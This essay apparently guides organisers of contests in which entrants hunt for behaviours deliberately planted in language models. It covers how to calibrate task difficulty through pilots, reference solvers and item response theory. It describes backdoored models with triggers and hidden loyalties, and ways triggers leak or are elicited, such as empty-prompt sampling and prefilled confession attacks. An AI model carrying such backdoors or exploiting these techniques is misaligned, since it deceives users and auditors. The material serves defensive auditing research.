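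The absolute numbers are not important. A contest that allows only 1,000 prompts can draw the first word from a list of 100 and the second from lists of 10, 30, 100 and 300. An entrant who uses the full allowance then has the same chances as in the middle column. The organisers should draw the words at random, or entrants will do better by guessing which words the organisers would be likely to choose.

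This calculation holds only if the model gives no sign that a guess is partly right. If it reacts even slightly to the first word on its own, an entrant can find that word in at most 10,000 guesses and then work through the second list. The four tasks then take at most 10,100, 10,300, 11,000 and 13,000 guesses, so every entrant in the table solves all of them and the tasks no longer distinguish between entrants. Entrants who have the weights may also be able to score the words on a published list one by one, so the calculation is more reliable when entrants have only black-box access.

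### Timed hints

Organisers can also build a ladder within a single task by releasing hints at fixed times and recording how many each team needed. They might start with the second word drawn from the full list, then publish a list of 3,000 candidates after one week, 1,000 after two, 300 after three and 100 after four. Each list contains the right word and is a subset of the previous list. The model, the access and the training stay the same throughout, so the organisers have to train only one model, but any quirk of that model affects every stage.

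Hints should shorten the search by a known factor. A hint that describes the hidden property may be useless, as several were in Lamerton and Roger's study of secret loyalties.

Hints also give teams a reason to wait. A guess made when the list has 100 words is 30 times as likely to succeed as one made when it has 3,000. If each team has a fixed total of guesses, it does better to save them until the last week, unless an early solution earns more than 30 times as many points. Nearly everyone then solves the task at the same stage. Giving teams a separate allowance of guesses for each stage, which expires when the next hint comes out, removes this problem.

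A ranked contest needs more rules to keep the hints fair. Organisers should write all the hints before the launch, so that they can't adapt one to a team they are watching, and check each against the finished model. They should announce the release dates in advance and publish each hint to everyone at once in the same place. Teams that solve the task in the same stage should count as tied, because otherwise the result may depend on who was awake when the hint appeared. Solvers need to keep quiet until the contest ends. Organisers should not give an informative reply to a private question unless every team sees it, though this rule is harder to follow than it sounds.

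### A puzzle that came out right by luck

In February 2025, Jane Street published a neural network that shows how much of a task's difficulty even careful designers leave to chance. Its designers set every weight by hand, as a whole number, so that the network computed md5, a standard hash function that turns any text into a 16-byte fingerprint. The last two layers compared this fingerprint with a stored one, and the network output a nonzero value only if the two fingerprints matched. Entrants received all the weights, one example input ("vegetable dog") and a suggestion to look at the last two layers first.

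The designers wanted people to work out what the network did, so they blocked obvious shortcuts such as following gradients backwards from the output. A student called Alex tried to find the input with a general-purpose solver, but it didn't finish even after he simplified the network from about two million nodes to 75,000. He made progress when he asked what kind of function a puzzle designer would choose to prevent search from working. He noticed that the layer widths repeated 32 times, learned from ChatGPT that common hash functions often have 32 blocks of computation, and identified md5 by comparing its output with the network's.

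Knowing the function would not normally be enough, because there is no practical way to reverse md5 for an arbitrary text. The designers therefore deliberately made the last step solvable by brute force. The answer was two lowercase English words separated by a space, and they put small hints about this in the puzzle's description and code. Ten thousand words form 100 million pairs, which a home computer can hash in minutes without running the network. This was the only part of the puzzle for which the designers could calculate the work required, and they kept it small because brute force wasn't the skill they were looking for.

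Even so, Alex got stuck on it. At an earlier stage he had tried pairs of words from a list of the 10,000 most common, and found nothing because the list was too short. His idea was right, but he got the same result as if it had been wrong. If the designers had published a word list, as in the spacing example, he would have finished days earlier.

Alex spent two of those days on a bug in the puzzle. For inputs longer than 32 characters, the network computed md5 incorrectly because it stored the text's length wrongly. He suspected that the bug was the key to the solution and traced it through the network block by block, but got no closer to the answer. When he wrote to the firm, it told him that the bug was unintentional and that he should try again. He then solved the puzzle with a longer word list. The exchange did no harm in a recruiting puzzle, but in a ranked contest it would have given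 him a valuable hint that no other entrant received.

The designers say they thought md5 was a good compromise between a network too simple to be interesting and one too complex to reverse, but they admit they got the difficulty right "mostly by luck". They could have relied less on luck if they had tested the network more. They could have found the bug by running the network on a few dozen texts of different lengths and comparing the results with those of an ordinary md5 program.

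## How can the ladder be tested before launch?

An afternoon of testing would have exposed the bug in Jane Street's md5 network. It takes longer to find out whether the rungs of a ladder have the right difficulty, because organisers have to watch people or AI agents attempt the tasks. Such a trial, or pilot, is expensive, so organisers should do the cheap checks first:

1. Check that each model shows the planted behaviour when it should, and not otherwise.
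2. Show that somebody can solve each task.
3. Run reference solvers on every task. These are fixed methods, people or AI agents of different strengths, whose success rates measure how hard the tasks are.
4. Check the order of the rungs and the gaps between them.
5. Keep, change or drop each task according to rules written before the pilot.

The simple attacks belong in the third step, as the weakest reference solver.

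### Does the model do what the organisers planted?

Training does not always produce the intended behaviour. Before one of its experiments, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* screened 13 models that the AuditBench team had made from Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter chat model. The researchers had recorded two rules before seeing any results. On prompts that should set off the behaviour, a model had to show it more than 50% of the time. It also had to show it more often than the original Qwen3-14B, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points. Only seven of the 13 passed.

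The second rule excludes behaviour that the base model shows anyway, but whether a model passes also depends on the number of prompts. Suppose a model shows the behaviour on 60% of prompts and the base model on 30%. With 50 prompts each, the interval for the gap runs from about 11 to 49 points, and the model fails. With 200, it runs from about 21 to 39 points, and the same model passes.

A model that fails the check may still be worth keeping. The six failures included flattery and self-promotion, which AuditBench's agent had reliably identified in the larger models using chat alone. The smaller models may have learned these behaviours less well, or the new prompts and the AI judge may have missed them. The study also describes some of the six, such as a loyalty to Russian interests, as subtle. If organisers drop every model that doesn't show its behaviour strongly, they will tend to keep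 the easy tasks. For a subtle behaviour, a lower threshold and more prompts would be better.

Neither rule limits how often the behaviour appears when it shouldn't, although the researchers wrote prompts that could measure this. For a model that was supposed to flatter only Anthropic's staff, they paired a message from someone at Anthropic with the same message from someone at OpenAI. They also paired a question about rats in a garage, meant to trigger a concern for animals, with one about a water leak in a garage.

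A contest needs a third rule to check for leaks, because a behaviour that leaks makes its task easier. If organisers send 100 prompts and see no leaks, the true leak rate could still be 3%, which would give an entrant who sends 100 prompts a 95% chance of seeing the payload. To be confident that the entrant's chance is at most 10%, organisers need about 28 times as many leak-free prompts as the entrant can send, which is about 2,800 here.

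They should also check for confessions and compare the rate with that of a clean control. In another experiment from the same study, the researchers tried ten attacks on five models with hidden behaviours and on five controls, collecting 100 replies per attack from each model. Some attacks wrote the start of the reply, such as "Honestly, the real reason I agree with flawed arguments is". An opening like this can draw a false confession from a clean model. The two groups confessed at indistinguishable rates, so an investigator could not use the attacks to tell which models had hidden behaviours.

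### Can anyone solve the task?

Organisers know the answer, so they struggle to judge whether anyone else could find it. A blind team, which knows only what entrants will know, gives much better evidence.

The ARC Prize Foundation does this on a large scale for its puzzles, which are meant to be feasible for ordinary people and hard for AI systems. In the second series, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report that 407 members of the public made 13,405 attempts at candidate puzzles and succeeded in 62% of them. A puzzle advanced only if at least two people solved some part of it within their first two attempts. The foundation had prepared more puzzles than it needed because it expected to reject some.

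The foundation also used the results to match its sets of puzzles. It measured a puzzle's difficulty by the share of people who fully solved it, and divided the puzzles so that average accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between the public and private sets. In the first series, the public evaluation puzzles had generally been easier than the private ones, so a good practice score could mislead entrants about the ranking.

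The third series consists of small video games without instructions. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten people tried each game, and at least two had to complete every level. When a game failed this test, its developer checked where players had quit and watched recordings of their attempts. The foundation also required that a program pressing buttons at random win a level at most once in 10,000 tries. It exempted the introductory levels, one of which random play wins once in 355 tries.

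Organisers of a hidden-property contest could copy both limits, but the first, which requires at least two of ten testers to solve a task, doesn't show that many people will solve it. A task that only one person in ten can solve would still pass 26% of the time, and one that three in ten can solve would pass 85% of the time.

Payment can distort such tests. The foundation paid testers a fixed fee plus $5 for every game they solved, and a few rushed through the session, abandoning hard games to try more easy ones. The foundation excluded their sessions. Including them would have made the hard games look harder.

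Every blind team may fail to solve the top rungs of a ladder in the time available. The organisers can then give a team hints, one at a time, and record which one leads to the solution. They might first reveal the kind of property, then the payload, then the region of the trigger, such as "digits of pi", and finally half of the trigger's words. If the team succeeds after learning the payload, the task is solvable, and the team was probably stuck because it couldn't recognise the payload. If the team types in the complete trigger and still sees nothing unusual, the task is broken.

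Designers can easily change too much after a failed test. *Unnecessarily detailed stories of my Mystery Hunt puzzles*, by the puzzle writer vEnhance (2021), describes a puzzle about codes that the first group couldn't solve because it used a convention nobody expects in such puzzles. vEnhance removed the convention but also spelled out the next step, and later testers complained that they were just following instructions. It took several more versions to make the clue vaguer again. Another puzzle improved with a smaller change, an easy extra example that made the rules clearer.

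### Which reference solvers?

The organisers should probably test the ladder with at least three reference solvers: a script that runs the simple attacks, an ordinary AI agent with standard tools, and the strongest agent or team they can get. Each should have the same access and budget as entrants, and the last two should attempt every task several times.

The strongest solver needs to invent methods as well as run existing ones. In the 2022 trojan contest, published detectors did little better than guessing on the evasive image classifiers, but two teams then sorted them perfectly.

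An agent's tools can matter as much as the model it runs on. On a variant of one ARC-AGI-3 game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with software that researchers at Duke University had written to manage its memory and let it run code. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the software. Organisers should therefore record the tools, prompts and budget used in each pilot run, along with the model and its result.

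Organizers should also count the tasks that at least one simple solver can solve. In the first ARC contest, in 2020, the best entry solved 20% of the private puzzles, but the entries between them solved 49%, mostly by brute-force search. Counting only the best entry's solutions would have missed more than half of the puzzles that such methods could solve.

### A formula for difficulty

Researchers who design exams have a standard way to turn such results into measures of difficulty. In an item response model, the chance that a solver of ability t passes a task of difficulty b is

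P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(t − b)))

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Ability and difficulty share one scale, and the task's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a solver has a 50% chance of success. The third number, a, is the task's discrimination, which determines how steeply that chance rises as ability passes b. If a is 1, a solver one unit above b succeeds 73% of the time, and a solver one unit below succeeds 27% of the time.

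*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applies this model to AI systems, treating each system as a candidate and each benchmark question as an exam question. In this model, the amount a task reveals about a solver's ability is called its information and equals a²P(1 − P). It is largest when success and failure are equally likely, and it falls towards zero when the result is nearly certain.

| Distance between ability and difficulty | Information if a = 1 | Information if a = 2 |
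|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

A task with high discrimination provides a lot of information about solvers whose ability is close to its difficulty and little about anyone else, so a ladder of such tasks needs closely spaced rungs.

Information from separate tasks adds up, and the standard error of an ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. Suppose a ladder has five rungs, one unit apart, each with one task and a discrimination of 1. For an entrant whose ability matches the middle rung, the total information is 0.85 and the standard error is 1.1 units, which is larger than the gap between rungs. With three tasks per rung, the standard error falls to 0.6 units.

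Organisers should not try to estimate a from a small pilot. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares estimates for a set of maths problems in several languages. The estimates of a hardly agreed between languages, with an average rank correlation of 0.10, and the study attributes this to the wording of the problems. If translating a problem can change its discrimination that much, three reference solvers can't be expected to measure it. It is safer to give every task the same a and estimate only the difficulties. (When entrants just have to say whether a hidden property is present, the formula also needs a lower limit of one half, since guessing succeeds that often.)

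A more serious weakness of the model for this kind of contest is that it gives each solver a single ability. One team may be good at comparing weights and another at questioning a language model, so they will find different tasks hard. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) handles this by placing solvers and tasks on a kind of map and including the distance between them in the calculation. A contest with a handful of tasks doesn't have enough data for that, but its organisers can still look at the raw results. If the script solves rung 4 but not rung 2, and the agent does the reverse, no single order of the rungs is right for both.

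### What a small pilot cannot tell

Ten failures in ten runs don't prove that a task is too hard. If the true success rate is p, the chance of ten failures is (1 − p)^10, which is still 5% when p is 26%. At that rate, an expected 13 of 50 teams would solve the task, and it would be a good rung.

The table gives the lowest and highest success rates that fit some other results. Each limit is a one-sided 95% bound.

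| Successes in the pilot | Lowest true rate | Highest true rate | Expected solvers among 50 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 26% | 0 to 13 |
| 5 of 10 | 22% | 78% | 11 to 39 |
| 10 of 10 | 74% | 100% | 37 to 50 |
| 0 of 30 | 0% | 9.5% | 0 to 5 |
| 15 of 30 | 34% | 66% | 17 to 33 |

A middling result is the most useful, even though it leaves a wide range of possible success rates. After five successes in ten runs, organisers can be fairly sure that the task is away from both extremes, which is all they need to know. Showing that a task is at the floor takes far more runs. Organisers would need 149 runs without a success to be confident that fewer than one team in 50 will solve it.

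Small pilots can also put the rungs in the wrong order. Suppose a solver's true success rate is 70% on one rung and 50% on the next. With ten runs on each, the solver will score higher on the harder rung 12% of the time, and the same on both another 12% of the time.

All of this assumes that the runs are independent, which they rarely are. Thirty runs may come from three agents with ten runs each. If each agent's method either works on a task or doesn't, the organisers have only three independent observations. Three failures leave open the possibility that 63% of the methods entrants might bring would work.

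Shared methods also affect the forecast for the contest. A success rate of 26% means about 13 solvers among 50 teams only if the teams succeed or fail independently. If they all run the same published attack, they may all succeed or all fail, and more pilot runs would not make such a task a good rung.

### A worked pilot

The following pilot is invented. The organisers have built five rungs with two models each, and they expect 50 teams. In the first check, one of the ten models shows its payload on only 41% of the prompts that contain the trigger, so they retrain it. They then run each of three reference solvers ten times on each rung, five times per model, for a total of 150 runs.

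They have written these rules in advance:

- Above the first rung, the script of simple attacks may succeed at most once in ten runs.
- No solver may do better on a rung than on the one below it by three or more successes.
- If a solver's results on a rung's two models differ by four or more successes, the organisers look for the cause and retrain a model if necessary.
- If, after any retraining, either of the two agents falls from at least eight successes to at most two between neighbouring rungs, the organisers add a rung between them. (The script doesn't count here, because it should fail on everything above the first rung.)
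- A rung that no reference solver passes stays only if a blind team can solve it with prepared hints.

| Rung | Script | Ordinary agent | Strongest agent | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | Keep as the entry rung |
| 2 | 0 | 7 | 10 | Keep |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 10 | Retrain both models and test again |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 | Retrain one model and test it again |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Try with hints; keep if a team solves it |

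Rung 3 breaks the first two rules. The script's output shows that sampling from an empty prompt reveals the trigger, so the organisers retrain both models with a smaller share of triggered examples. In the second round, the script never succeeds, the ordinary agent succeeds four times and the strongest agent nine times.

All five of the strongest agent's successes on rung 4 came on the same model, although the total looks ideal. The agent's records show that this model printed one of its training examples when asked to continue raw text. After the organisers retrain the model, the strongest agent solves it in two of five runs and still never solves the other model. The ordinary agent solves neither. The strongest agent's successes now fall from nine on rung 3 to two on rung 4, so the organisers have to add a rung between them. The strongest agent solves the new rung in six of ten runs.

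On rung 5, a blind team finds the trigger after the third of four hints, so the organisers keep the rung and prepare in case nobody solves it. The solvers have made 225 runs, including repeats and runs on the new rung.

Setting a = 1 in the formula gives a rough estimate of the spacing. The ordinary agent's seven successes on rung 2 and four on rung 3 put those rungs 1.3 units apart, with a standard error of 0.9. The strongest agent's nine successes on rung 3 and two on rung 4 put those rungs 3.6 units apart, with a standard error of 1.3. The second gap looks nearly three times as wide as the first, but with so few runs the difference could easily be chance. Adding the extra rung was still sensible, because an unnecessary rung does much less harm than a gap that contains most of the teams.

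Fixed rules matter because organisers will have spent weeks on these models and will want to keep them. Without the third rule, they could easily have declared the difficulty perfect after seeing the five successes on rung 4.

### Do pilots predict results?

There is little direct evidence on this, because organisers of hidden-property contests don't seem to have published pilot results alongside their contest results. The closest well-documented case is the MIT Mystery Hunt, a weekend puzzle contest whose winners write the next year's puzzles. Testing there gave a badly wrong estimate of the overall difficulty.

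A team called teammate wrote the 2023 Mystery Hunt. Chen writes in *Mystery Hunt 2023* that the usual process required two clean test-solves of every puzzle, and each tester rated its difficulty from 1 to 6. The Hunt was still far too hard. It ran into Monday, and the organisers gave out many free answers.

Alex Irpan, another of the writers, mainly blames calibration. Too little testing would have left some puzzles too hard and others too easy, but nearly all the errors went in one direction. Irpan believes that the ratings were fairly consistent with one another, with puzzles rated 3 really being easier than those rated 4, but that the whole scale had shifted. A 3 was supposed to match a particular round of the 2022 Hunt, yet the team took longer on its own 3s than it had on that round.

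He suggests several reasons, most of which could apply to a contest on language models:

- Testers worked in groups of two to four, and the writers overestimated how much more a full-sized team could do.
- A coordinator matched puzzles to testers' interests, so maths puzzles went to people who liked maths.
- Groups gave formal feedback only after solving a puzzle, so those that got stuck often left no rating.
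- Test groups started together at a fixed time, whereas real teams drift into a puzzle one by one and have less patience with a tedious start.

One puzzle also became much harder after testing because somebody edited the Wikipedia page it relied on. A hidden-property contest runs the same risk if it depends on an online service or on a chatbot that entrants are likely to use.

Irpan proposes solving one or two old puzzles again under the same conditions as the new ones, though he says he has never known anyone to do this. Contest organisers could run their reference solvers on a task from an earlier contest if they know how many entrants solved it. If only three of 100 entrants solved the task and the strongest agent solves it every time, the organisers know roughly how the agent compares with entrants of that time. They should first retrain the task's model with a new trigger, because an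 AI agent may have read the published solution.

Testers may also discount their own evidence. In an earlier post, *A Prelude to the Inevitable Long Post About MIT Mystery Hunt 2023*, Irpan (2023) recalls testing a puzzle for the 2013 Hunt as a new student, which took him nine hours over a week. He reported that it seemed long but assumed that "real" solvers would be much faster. The 2013 Hunt also ran into Monday.

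A test of the whole event might catch problems that separate tests miss. Chen thinks most of the individual puzzles he saw were defensible, but that the team should have watched the difficulty of entire rounds. It had far too few people who hadn't already seen the puzzles to do that. The 2024 writers tried a nearly complete test in December, but too many solvers dropped out, according to */dev/joe's Experience Constructing MIT Mystery Hunt 2024*. Experienced members then read through the puzzles that the remaining testers wouldn't reach and chose some to retest. In the last two weeks, the team replaced a few puzzles that seemed too long or had other problems. A contest with five rungs is small enough for one team to attempt in full, so its organisers have less reason to skip a complete test.

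Entrants have a related problem when they predict their own results from practice tasks. ARC Prize reports that the third-placed entrant in the first round of its 2026 contest found tests on the public games an unreliable guide to leaderboard results. The public games were deliberately easier than the private ones.

The Mystery Hunt evidence comes from participants' recollections, and puzzle hunts differ from contests about language models in many ways. Still, it suggests that a pilot is a better guide to which tasks are harder than to how many teams will solve them. This gives organisers another reason to include spare rungs at both ends of the ladder.

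### When the entrants are AI agents

Organisers can test the same task repeatedly with an AI agent, because an agent that starts afresh has no memory of its last attempt, whereas a person can be a blind tester only once. But runs of the same agent resemble each other, so several different agents are more useful than many runs of one. Using a commercial agent also means sending the tasks to another company. The ARC Prize Foundation accepts a small risk of leaks when it tests such models, and keeps a separate set of 55 games for these tests. A contest could similarly have outside agents work on sister models, trained by the same recipe but with different triggers.

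Most entrants will use agents as well. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a contest to train the best small language model within ten minutes on eight high-end chips. Over eight weeks, more than 1,000 people made over 2,000 submissions, and the vast majority mentioned using coding agents. The agents made experiments easier to run and helped less experienced people take part. Many submissions were small changes to the leading entries at the time. When an entry that broke the rules got an unusually good score, other people's agents sometimes copied it and built on the same invalid approach.

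If a hidden-property contest had a public leaderboard and published methods, this kind of copying would make entrants succeed and fail together. The organisers could reduce it by keeping submissions private until the end. The pilot should also test the marking. OpenAI at times received hundreds of submissions a day and had to build an automated checker during the contest, with people reviewing the entries it flagged. Before launch, organisers can send the marking system a few hundred entries, including duplicates and known wrong answers, and check which ones it accepts.

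OpenAI doesn't say whether its contest became easier as agents improved, but the first series of ARC puzzles shows how quickly that can happen. According to Chollet and colleagues, the best scores were still around 34% in early 2024. Late that year, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on a hidden set of the puzzles at an estimated $200 per puzzle, and 88% at an estimated $20,000 per puzzle. A pilot at the start of 2024 would have shown that most of these puzzles were too hard for AI systems, but by the end of the year an entrant with access to that model and enough money could have solved most of them.

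If the rungs are two units apart in the formula and the typical agent improves by two units between pilot and launch, each rung becomes as easy as the one below it was in the pilot. The rungs stay in the same order, but the bottom one becomes useless and the top one may be too easy.

Organisers should therefore repeat the strongest solver's runs in the last week or two before launch, using the best agent entrants will be able to get. If a stronger agent comes out during the contest, they can run it on the unsolved rungs and decide whether to release a harder spare, under conditions they announced at the start. They should also publish the agent's version, tools, budget and test date with each difficulty estimate, because a result such as two successes in ten on rung 4 will mean little a year later without them.
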